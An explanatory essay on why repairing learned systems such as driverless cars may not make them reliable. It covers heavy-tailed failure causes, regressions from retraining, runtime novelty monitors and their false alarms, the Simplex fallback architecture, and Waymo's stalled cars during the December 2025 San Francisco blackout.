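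Engineers who expect repair to succeed usually have a reliability growth model in mind, a simple version of which assumes that each repair removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. One program in the experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed roughly fit this pattern. Its second through sixth repairs each removed, on average, about three quarters of the remaining failures.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing each failure after it happens may never make driverless cars safe enough, because the real world may contain too many rare hazards. The title refers to heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare events together make up a large part of the total.

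Two hypothetical fleets of cars both fail once per million miles. In fleet A, ten causes each account for 10% of the failures. In fleet B, ten thousand causes each account for 0.01%. Engineers repair each cause perfectly the first time it produces a failure. After ten repairs to each fleet, fleet A no longer fails, while fleet B still fails at 99.9% of its original rate.

The share of the original failure rate that one should expect to remain after m miles is

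R(m) = Σ pᵢ · e^(−λ·pᵢ·m)

where λ is the original number of failures per mile and pᵢ is the share that cause i accounts for. The exponential term is the probability that cause i has not yet produced a failure, in which case nobody has repaired it. The table adds a fleet C, in which five causes account for 10% each and five thousand for 0.01% each.

| Miles driven | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
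| 10 million | 36.8% | 99.9% | 68.3% |
| 23 million | 10.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% |
| 100 million | less than 0.01% | 99.0% | 49.5% |

Fleet A eliminates 90% of its failures in 23 million miles, while fleet B would need 23 billion miles. Fleet C is probably the most realistic of the three. Its failure rate falls by almost half in the first 23 million miles, which its owner could easily mistake for reliability growth, and then barely changes. A company therefore can't tell from early progress whether its failures have a heavy tail.

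The argument depends on what counts as one cause. If every odd arrangement of cones needs its own repair, there may be thousands of causes. But a single change that makes the car slow down whenever it can't interpret the lane ahead may deal with most of these arrangements. After one flood, engineers can also simulate floods of many depths on many roads instead of waiting for each to occur. Both points weaken Koopman's conclusion, but only for hazards that resemble something the engineers have already seen or imagined.

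Restricting where the cars drive is the broadest repair. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the closure looks like. But passengers lose freeway service, and Woods would say the restriction shrinks the system's envelope without improving how the system performs at the envelope's edge.

Waymo's record doesn't fit either model well. Reliability growth predicts that a repaired problem will mostly stay repaired, and the heavy-tail argument predicts that the next failure will usually be something new. The closed-lane entries match neither prediction. They look more like the result of imperfect repairs, which the calculation above assumes don't happen, or of a small heavy tail of different failures within what Waymo treated as one problem. Hogan expects the company to improve "recall by recall", but he also says there are a million more what-ifs in the social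 side of driving. Both can be true only if each recall resolves a great many of those what-ifs.

### Why retraining differs from patching code

A learned component has no single faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain it. Waymo didn't say in its June report how much of its update was retraining and how much was new hand-written rules.

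Retraining can affect cases that nobody meant to change, because every input uses the same parameters. Suppose training takes one small step to reduce the loss on a picture x that the model got wrong. The loss on any other picture z then changes by approximately

−η · (∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z))

Here η is the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on x would change if that parameter increased. The dot between the two gradients means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

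In a model with two parameters and a step size of 0.01, if the gradient for x is (3, 1), the step lowers the loss on x by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10. The loss on a picture with the gradient (1, −3) doesn't change, since 3 − 3 = 0. For a picture with the gradient (−2, 1), the sum is −6 + 1 = −5, so its loss goes up by 0.05. If the model was only just getting that picture right, it may now get it wrong.

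The second picture could look similar to x to a person, such as one of the same cones at night. Whether it benefits depends on the gradients, which need not match a person's idea of similarity. Similarly, in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot policy trained on an earlier benchmark's changed scenes had no overall advantage on new changes made before a task began.

A regression is damage to cases that used to work, and it is easy to miss in an average. Suppose an update raises a classifier's score on 10,000 test pictures from 91% to 92%. The update may have fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 300 and introduced 200. In the second case the regression rate is 2%, and engineers will see it only if they compare the old and new models picture by picture.

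Some measured regressions are far larger. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the June version did better on questions that require combining several facts. These are old models, and because OpenAI did not explain what it had changed, the drop can't be attributed to any particular repair. But the comparison shows that an update can improve one ability while badly damaging another. The extra training against shortcuts in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also made models worse on some other images.

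Hand-written code has regressions too. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined repairs to bugs in released versions of four operating systems, including Linux. About 15% to 24% of the repairs they sampled were themselves wrong and affected users. Retraining carries the same risk but removes a defence against it. Somebody can review a changed line of code and reason about which other parts of the program rely on it, but nobody can do this for millions of slightly changed parameters.

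The usual safeguard is to keep every past failure as a test and run all of these tests on each new version. This works well for the recorded failures, but a case that has always worked, and that nobody thought to record, can still break without warning.

### What a good average record implies

Waymo can reasonably answer the charge that its cars keep failing by pointing out that it now operates in 15 American cities, and that more driving brings more rare events even if the software doesn't get worse. Suppose a confusing closure leads a car into a closed lane once every 10 million freeway miles. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a week will make this mistake about every ten weeks. If the fleet grows to five million miles a week, the mistake will happen about every two weeks with the same software. Even if engineers halve the rate per mile as the fleet grows, the mistake will happen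 two and a half times as often as before.

It is unclear how far this explains what happened in the autumn of 2026. The number of driverless cars covered by Waymo's recalls rose by only about 18% between April and November, but freeway miles may have grown much faster than the fleet.

Rivers reports that Waymo also claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on matching the roads and conditions in which the two groups drive. But a difference that large would be hard to explain by a poor match alone. If the figure is even roughly right, the cars have prevented many injuries, and the average already includes any rare situations they met.

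A good average is much weaker evidence of how the cars behave in any one rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and driverless cars have one. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 is in a closed lane, where driverless cars have serious crashes 100 times as often as people do, or 2,000 times per 100 million miles. In 100 million miles, they would drive 1,000 miles in closed lanes and have 0.02 serious crashes there. Their total would rise from 1 to 1.02, and the company could still report about 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

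The extra 0.02 hardly matters for the public as a whole, but it matters a great deal to road workers, who would bear nearly all of it and gain little from the safer driving elsewhere. The calculation also treats crashes as separate events, but Waymo's cars share their software and can make the same mistake together, as seven did on 18 May. A rare situation that affects many cars at once could therefore do more harm than past averages suggest.

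Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as delaying a fire engine. They would exclude the reported closed-lane entries, the Zoox car at the fire, and the Waymo taxis that stalled in the December 2025 blackout. In July, America's top car safety official said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

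This evidence does not show whether California was right to impose its ban. If Waymo's passengers now take freeway trips with human drivers instead, the ban could cause more ordinary crashes than it prevents in construction zones. To find out, we would need to compare the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers on freeways alone, including construction zones.

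## Can a system notice that it has left the conditions it was built for?

Waymo repaired its software after its cars had driven into closed lanes. A car that could detect when a scene was unlike anything it was built for might have responded cautiously the first time. Engineers try to provide this ability with a run-time monitor, which separately checks a running system for signs that its assumptions no longer hold.

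### Why a model's own confidence is a poor alarm

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, so the cheapest monitor raises an alarm whenever the highest probability is low. To produce the probabilities, a classifier computes a score z for every class it knows and converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

P(class k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and gives a picture a score of 8 for cat and 2 for dog. The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 99.8%. Scores of −3 and −9 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, even though two low scores may mean that the picture resembles neither animal. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "neither".

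Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, with the detection threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed.

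Low confidence can also be a false alarm. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and models are less confident in labelling them, even though their training data included plenty of such pictures. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones. The probability that a random unfamiliar picture looked more suspicious than a random multi-object one (the AUROC) was only about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5.

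### Unusual inputs and disagreeing models

Another kind of monitor measures how far an input lies from the training examples. Comparing pixels works badly, so engineers usually compare features, the numbers that a network computes just before its class scores. They record the average and spread of the features for each class, then measure the distance from a new input to the nearest class. If a single feature averages 10 for cats, with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 16 has a squared distance from the cat class of ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to many features and accounts for features that vary together.

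However, a network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Larger models learn richer features, but on a harder set of unfamiliar pictures, even the largest model they tested left an error of over 5% that no method based on its features could remove.

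Selecting the features that best revealed unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar picture did worse on other kinds, so an engineer would have to know which kind to expect before choosing them.

Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and watch for disagreement. If H is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, then

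disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose one copy assigns a picture a 99% probability of showing a cat and a 1% probability of showing a dog, and another copy assigns the reverse. Their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each copy's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both copies output 50/50, the disagreement is zero, because both outputs indicate that the picture is ambiguous.

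Comparing the answers of several trained copies of a model separates two kinds of doubt that a single probability mixes together. But copies trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that more data makes this worse, because with unlimited ordinary data the copies would agree about every input, including unfamiliar ones. In their experiment with a related statistical method, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

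### The conformal p-value and its guarantee

Every score of this kind needs a threshold. Conformal anomaly detection offers a way to choose one with a known rate of false alarms. Engineers set aside some ordinary examples, the calibration set, and compute a strangeness score α for each. When a new input arrives with the score α_new, its p-value is

p = (number of calibration examples with α ≥ α_new) / (number of calibration examples)

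The monitor flags an input if its p-value, the share of calibration pictures at least as strange as the input, is below a chosen level ε. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 2,040 calibration pictures. A picture stranger than all but 10 of them has a p-value of 10/2,040, or about 0.5%, so the monitor flags it.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the strangest 1% is about 1%. Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction makes the bound exact. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely.

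The guarantee holds for any strangeness score, even one that assigns numbers at random. It therefore limits false alarms on ordinary inputs but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any unfamiliar ones.

### The Vanderbilt monitors

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) at Vanderbilt University built two conformal monitors for vehicles, described in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their main test used a simulated emergency braking system, in which a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images and a learned controller sets the brakes. The approaching car starts about 100 metres from the stopped one, at 90 to 100 km/h, and should stop one to three metres short of it.

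The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, which affects the images but not the tyres' grip. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network on 8,160 images with rain settings up to 20, and its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the obstacle.

One monitor uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from that code. The network learns to redraw ordinary pictures well, so the monitor uses the difference between a picture and its redrawn version as the strangeness score. It redraws each frame several times (ten in the standard setup) with small random variations. The other monitor uses a network trained to map ordinary pictures close to a central point. Its score is the distance from that point, and it uses the last ten frames together.

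The camera takes 20 frames a second, so flagging 1% of ordinary frames would mean a false alarm every five seconds. Both monitors therefore combine ten p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ [ ∏ a · p_k^(a−1) ] da

M becomes large only when many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million.

This makes the monitors steadier but weakens the guarantee. Successive frames look alike, and ten redrawings of one frame all come from the same image, so a single harmless oddity can lower all ten p-values. A speed-limit sign had this effect in one ordinary run. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by a search instead of deriving them from ε.

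In 200 simulated approaches, the rain stayed within the training range 108 times and exceeded it 92 times. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs, and they detected all 92 of the others. The average delay was between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds after the rain left the training range, in which time a car at 90 km/h travels 15 to 25 metres.

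These are good results, but the test was small. If an ordinary run lasts about seven seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe, 108 runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms in that time could still raise one about every four minutes. The redrawing monitor was also too slow to keep up with the frames, which arrived every 50 milliseconds. With 20 redrawings, it needed 75 milliseconds per frame, while the other monitor needed about 2 milliseconds.

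In another test, painted lines on the road misled a different driving network. The monitors raised alarms in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the monitors had also correctly detected something unusual, but the driving network handled it.

Koutsoukos reports a harder test in the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. A monitor trained on airport pictures of aeroplanes and ground vehicles had to flag pictures of people as unknown. Its AUROC was about 0.85, which means it scored a random picture of a person as less unusual than a random picture of an aeroplane or ground vehicle about 15% of the time.

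### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor detects 95% of novel inputs but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million inputs, it would raise 95 true alarms on the 100 novel inputs and about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true.

The same monitor would look excellent in a test where 46% of the inputs are novel, as in the Vanderbilt braking runs.

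| Per million inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 is novel | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 46% are novel | 437,000 | 5,400 | 98.8% |

The false-alarm rate in the first case would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are.

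Novel conditions often last long enough for a monitor to accumulate evidence, though waiting delays its response. Heavy rain, for example, fills thousands of camera frames. But harmless oddities can also last, such as a strange advertisement on the bus in front, which may stay in view for ten minutes.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. A car that slows slightly can tolerate many more false alarms than one that stops in its lane. A person who has to check each alarm will probably stop paying attention if almost all of them are false.

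### What ordinary data cannot reveal

Better algorithms can lower both kinds of error, but there is a theoretical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied a learner that is trained only on ordinary examples and then tested on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable for a class of situations if a single algorithm approaches the best achievable performance in every situation in the class as its training data grow. They proved that detection is not learnable for several broad classes.

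Engineers can't tell from ordinary training data alone which alarm would best detect a fault. Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault shifts the average to 2. A reading of 2 is then about seven times as likely under the fault as in ordinary use, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less likely, so the best alarm responds only to high readings. If the fault shifted the average to −2 instead, the best alarm would respond only to low ones. The ordinary training data would be the same in both cases. An alarm for both extremes would catch some faults of either kind, but it would do worse than the alarm designed for the fault that occurs.

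In this example the ordinary and faulty readings overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For a common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but so large that meeting this condition helps little in practice.

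The theorems don't rule out useful monitors. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is too pessimistic. The earlier definition requires one amount of training data to be enough for every situation in the class. If the required amount can vary with the situation, several of the negative results become positive. This helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well in practice. But an engineer who doesn't know which situation she faces can't tell whether she has enough data.

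### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Li and colleagues argue that a monitor based on a classifier can detect whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that neither is the same as coming from a new source. They think this mismatch is fundamental and that better scoring formulas won't remove it.

One obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add an "anything else" class. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines. Another way is to train the model to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated pictures. This improved detection in most tests of new classes, but it lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar pictures by over 10%, so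 it can make the model itself more brittle.

Even a perfect novelty detector would raise some false alarms and miss some failures. In the painted-line test, about a third of the alarms concerned lines that didn't cause a crash. Missed failures are worse, and they can happen because a model can fail on an input that looks entirely ordinary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes inputs outside the training distribution from inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those on which this particular model is not accurate enough. An input can fall into only one of these categories.

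A novelty alarm is still useful evidence of trouble if a model fails on, say, 20% of unusual inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. How useful it is depends on these two failure rates, which a test of novelty detection alone does not measure.

### Monitoring the property that matters

One approach is to monitor the safety requirement directly. In the braking example, the car has to know its distance from the obstacle. A radar could measure that distance separately, and an 11-metre difference between the radar and camera measurements would justify an alarm whether or not the rain looked unusual. Dario and colleagues explain that traditional safety monitors work this way, but that the approach is difficult to apply to tasks such as interpreting a complicated scene, which have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

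Engineers can also monitor whether the stated conditions of use still hold. Dario and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. A monitor could compare the aircraft's position and speed with the operational design domain, or check the brightness of the image and whether the runway has the expected shape. An alarm from such a check is easy to interpret because it identifies the broken assumption.

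Strict limits can produce needless alarms. The Michigan State test rover that Langford describes requires a friction reading of 2, so a reading of 1.9 caused by slight noise breaks the rule. A relaxed version of the rule gives each reading a score, which falls linearly from 1 at a reading of 2 to 0 at a reading of 1.5. A reading of 1.9 scores 0.8 and passes, since the required score is 0.5.

A system that checks each measurement separately can miss conditions in which its model fails. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) examines a model that uses eight processor measurements to help manage a computer's resources. The inputs on which the model failed badly had a different pattern from the training data on all eight measurements, but no single measurement was enough to detect the failures.

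A deeper limit, according to Dario and colleagues, is that engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the conditions. Writing down the conditions they do know is still worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues recommend that each learned component come with a contract listing its assumptions, such as sensor quality and maximum delay. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a normal-looking answer, which would make some silent failures visible.

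### MoDALAS and the prediction of failure

Another way to address the criticism is to predict failure directly. Langford does this with a behaviour oracle, a second neural network that takes the same camera image as an object detector and predicts how well the detector will perform.

Training the oracle requires examples of failure. Like Enki, a program called Enlil adds simulated conditions such as fog to ordinary pictures, but it searches for fogs that look different from one another and affect the detector in the same way. It collects equal numbers for three categories:

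- the detector finds noticeably fewer objects overall, with recall (the share of objects it finds) down by more than 5%;
- it does not, but its recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%;
- neither happens.

The balance across categories matters because random sampling produces few examples of some. On the KITTI street scenes, an oracle trained on 1,200 random fogs never recognised the pedestrian category, while one trained on 1,200 fogs from Enlil recognised it 90% of the time.

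Langford tested the oracles on pictures from KITTI and a Waymo data set, with simulated weather. The table shows how often the oracles trained on 1,200 conditions recognised the first category (harmful) and the last (harmless).

| Condition | Harmful, KITTI | Harmless, KITTI | Harmful, Waymo | Harmless, Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 98.5% | 76.4% | 97.8% | 76.4% |
| Lens flare | 85.0% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
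| Raindrop on the lens | 89.3% | 88.3% | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Falling rain | 89.7% | 27.3% | 82.1% | 36.0% |

The oracles flagged most of the harmful conditions, but also most of the harmless rain. Even the 12% false-alarm rate for harmless raindrops would be a problem for a system that rarely met harmful ones. The weather was also simulated. Langford shows two photographs with real raindrops, and the oracle flagged both, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

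MoDALAS, short for Model-Driven Assurance for Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems, connects an oracle to a system's safety goals. Developers break a goal such as "navigate safely" into smaller requirements that software can check while the system runs. For the rover, MoDALAS uses three levels of predicted damage. Category 0 means that recall falls by less than 5%, category 1 that it falls by 5% to 10%, and category 2 that it falls further. The list of requirements then includes

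IF category = 1 THEN distance ≥ 1.0 AND speed ≤ 0.2

IF category = 2 THEN speed = 0

Here distance is the gap the rover must keep from objects. In Langford's example, a lorry on a building site raises a dust cloud, and the oracle predicts category 1. The rover is moving too fast for the new requirement, so the feedback loop selects a prepared response that slows the rover and widens the gap. When the dust settles, the loop restores the old settings.

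The alarm has an advantage over a novelty score because it reflects how well the detector is working, so strange-looking dust that does not impair the detector should not slow the rover. Langford demonstrated the design with a prototype and worked through dust and lens-flare scenarios, but did not report how often the complete system misses failures or slows the rover needlessly.

Like Enki, however, an oracle covers only the conditions that developers thought to simulate. A novelty score needs no list of conditions, but it doesn't show whether a new condition is harmful. Dario and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of monitor. This seems sensible, although two monitors that each raise false alarms will raise more of them together.

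### How well do monitors predict robot failures?

Recent tests on robots directly measure how well a monitor predicts failure. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.5. It is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well five novelty scores indicated failure in π₀.₅, a robot policy that succeeded in 40.3% of its runs. Their balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks used to train the monitors and from 0.55 to 0.70 on new tasks. Novelty was therefore only weakly informative about failure.

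*ReAP* (2026) combines a detector for signs of failure in the current scene with a predictor that estimates the risk of the robot's next action. The table compares its balanced accuracy on three real-robot tasks with that of four other monitors.

| Monitor | What it measures | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND | Novelty | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
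| LogpZO | Novelty | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| STAC | Consistency of actions over time | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
| FIPER | Novelty and uncertainty about actions | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| ReAP | Signs of failure and predicted risk | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

ReAP did best or tied for best on every task, which supports the case for predicting failure. But a simple novelty score came within a point of ReAP at stacking plates. FIPER tied for first on the cube task but performed near chance on the cloth task, so an engineer can't safely assume that the best monitor for one task will work on another.

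The robot also failed often in these tests, in 25% to 50% of its runs. If a more reliable robot failed once in 100 runs, a monitor that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs would raise 11 false alarms for every true one.

Some published scores may also reflect elapsed time more than the robot's behavior. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a counter that tracked only how far a run had gone reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000, presumably because successful runs end early and failing ones continue until time runs out. Another monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was restricted to the early part of each run. A robot that has spent five minutes on a one-minute task probably does need help, but a monitor that relies on elapsed time will often warn too late to prevent the failure.

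## What should a system do when it cannot handle its situation?

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the system has a better option than continuing. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a pavement that workers have dug up, and its monitor detects that the scene is unfamiliar. The robot could stop. It could hand control to a simpler program that only creeps forward and brakes for obstacles. It could give up on delivering the parcel by noon and try only to stay out of people's way. Or it could send a picture to an employee and wait for instructions. Engineers have to prepare each of these responses in advance.

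| Response | What engineers must prepare | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A state in which standing still is safe | The stopped machine becomes an obstacle |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A verified controller, and a boundary around the situations it can recover from | The switch comes too late |
| Lower the goals | A decision about which goals matter most | The system gives up the wrong goal |
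| Ask a person | Enough people, and a working connection to them | Too many machines ask at once |

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often want to use a component that they can't verify, such as a neural network, without relying on it for safety. In the Simplex architecture, they pair it with a simple controller that they can verify, and a monitor switches control between the two.

The computer scientist Lui Sha, who helped to develop the idea, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). In his example, engineers have a slow program, bubble sort, that they have proved correct, and a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. They run the fast program with a time limit and let it move items around but not add, delete or change any. One quick pass through the list then shows whether it is in order.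 If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the combined system always sorts correctly, however many bugs the fast program has.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover if the command went ahead, and it allows the command if so and rejects it otherwise. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

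The second controller has to be different from the first. Ariane 5's active and backup units ran the same software, so both failed, the backup just before the active one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component can also share design faults, and recommends backups that use a different kind of algorithm or sensor.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Simplex is safe only if the switch happens while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake at 5 m/s². From a speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so at 20 m/s the switch must happen at least 40 metres from the wall.

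A monitor that switches at 40 metres may switch too late. If it runs every tenth of a second, the learned controller could accelerate at up to, say, 3 m/s² before the monitor runs again. In the worst case, the car would then be about 2 metres closer to the wall and moving at 20.3 m/s, and it would need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 43.2 metres, a distance based on the worst state that the next command could lead to rather than on the present state.

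With a real machine, the boundary is harder to find. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a small neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The simple controller can rescue the pendulum from some states and not from others, and nobody can calculate the exact boundary between them. They approximated it from the inside with the region

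xᵀPx < 1

where x lists the two angles and two speeds that describe the pendulum, and P is a table of numbers chosen to make the region as large as possible. The left-hand side works as an index of instability. If only the pendulum's tilt mattered, the index might be the tilt in degrees, squared and divided by 400. It would be 0.25 at 10 degrees and reach the limit of 1 at 20 degrees.

The monitor switches control from the network to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 or the network's commands arrive late. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which keeps the system from switching rapidly between the two controllers. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose its balance under the network's control, the simple controller brought it back, and the network took over again.

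Nesti and colleagues did not look one step ahead because they had little computing time to spare, their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the true region, and no single command in their experiments threw the pendulum beyond recovery. They advise other designers to allow for the possibility that a single command could do so. They also simulated many states on the edge of the estimated region, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and the simple controller recovered from all of them. They point out that such a check can't give an absolute guarantee.

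Drawing the region too small is safe, but it makes the monitor step in when it doesn't need to. If engineers assumed that the car could brake at only 2.5 m/s², the monitor would step in about 80 metres from the wall, and the learned controller would seldom drive near anything. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interventions for a robot that follows a path. They calculate many regions in advance, each for a narrow range of conditions, and the robot assembles the relevant ones as it drives. It can also choose among several simple controllers. The choice took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. In simulations and on a real robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when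 a learned controller was driving.

A region is only as accurate as the physical model used to compute it. On ice, the car might brake at 1 m/s². If the monitor still switched at 43.2 metres, the car would hit the wall at almost 18 m/s, even though the monitor and the simple controller had both worked as designed. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model and triggers a switch if the difference grows too large. The simple controller also compensates for the change. The proof covers damage such as a worn wheel with more friction, but it requires a known limit on the size of the change and assumes that no sensor or motor fails. The method therefore tolerates a larger set of disturbances, but designers must still specify that set.

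Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for machines controlled by large general-purpose models, if the backup is simple enough to verify. A backup for a pendulum is easier to verify than one for a taxi. Braking to a halt is simple, but an engineer can't determine from physics alone whether a halted taxi is safe.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it could go, and waited in place for the answer.

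In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo did not explain the timing in the filing. It suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

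The filing counts 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, when 829 Waymo cars spent some time there. A stoppage is a stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo had at first refused to give the regulator the number, citing trade secrets. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so we can't compare it with the 7,000 crossings to get a failure rate.

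The city's account comes mainly from a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, said that dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One member of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the same hearing. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

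### How a backlog forms

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how many its staff could answer, so this example of how a backlog grows uses invented figures. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a minute and its remote staff can answer 70. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after an hour 1,800 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits about 26 minutes. If requests now fall to 50 a minute, the staff need another hour and a half to clear the backlog.

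In a smaller fleet, the queue would level off sooner, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But about 30% of the cars would be standing still by then, leaving the other 70% to send the 70 requests a minute that the staff could handle.

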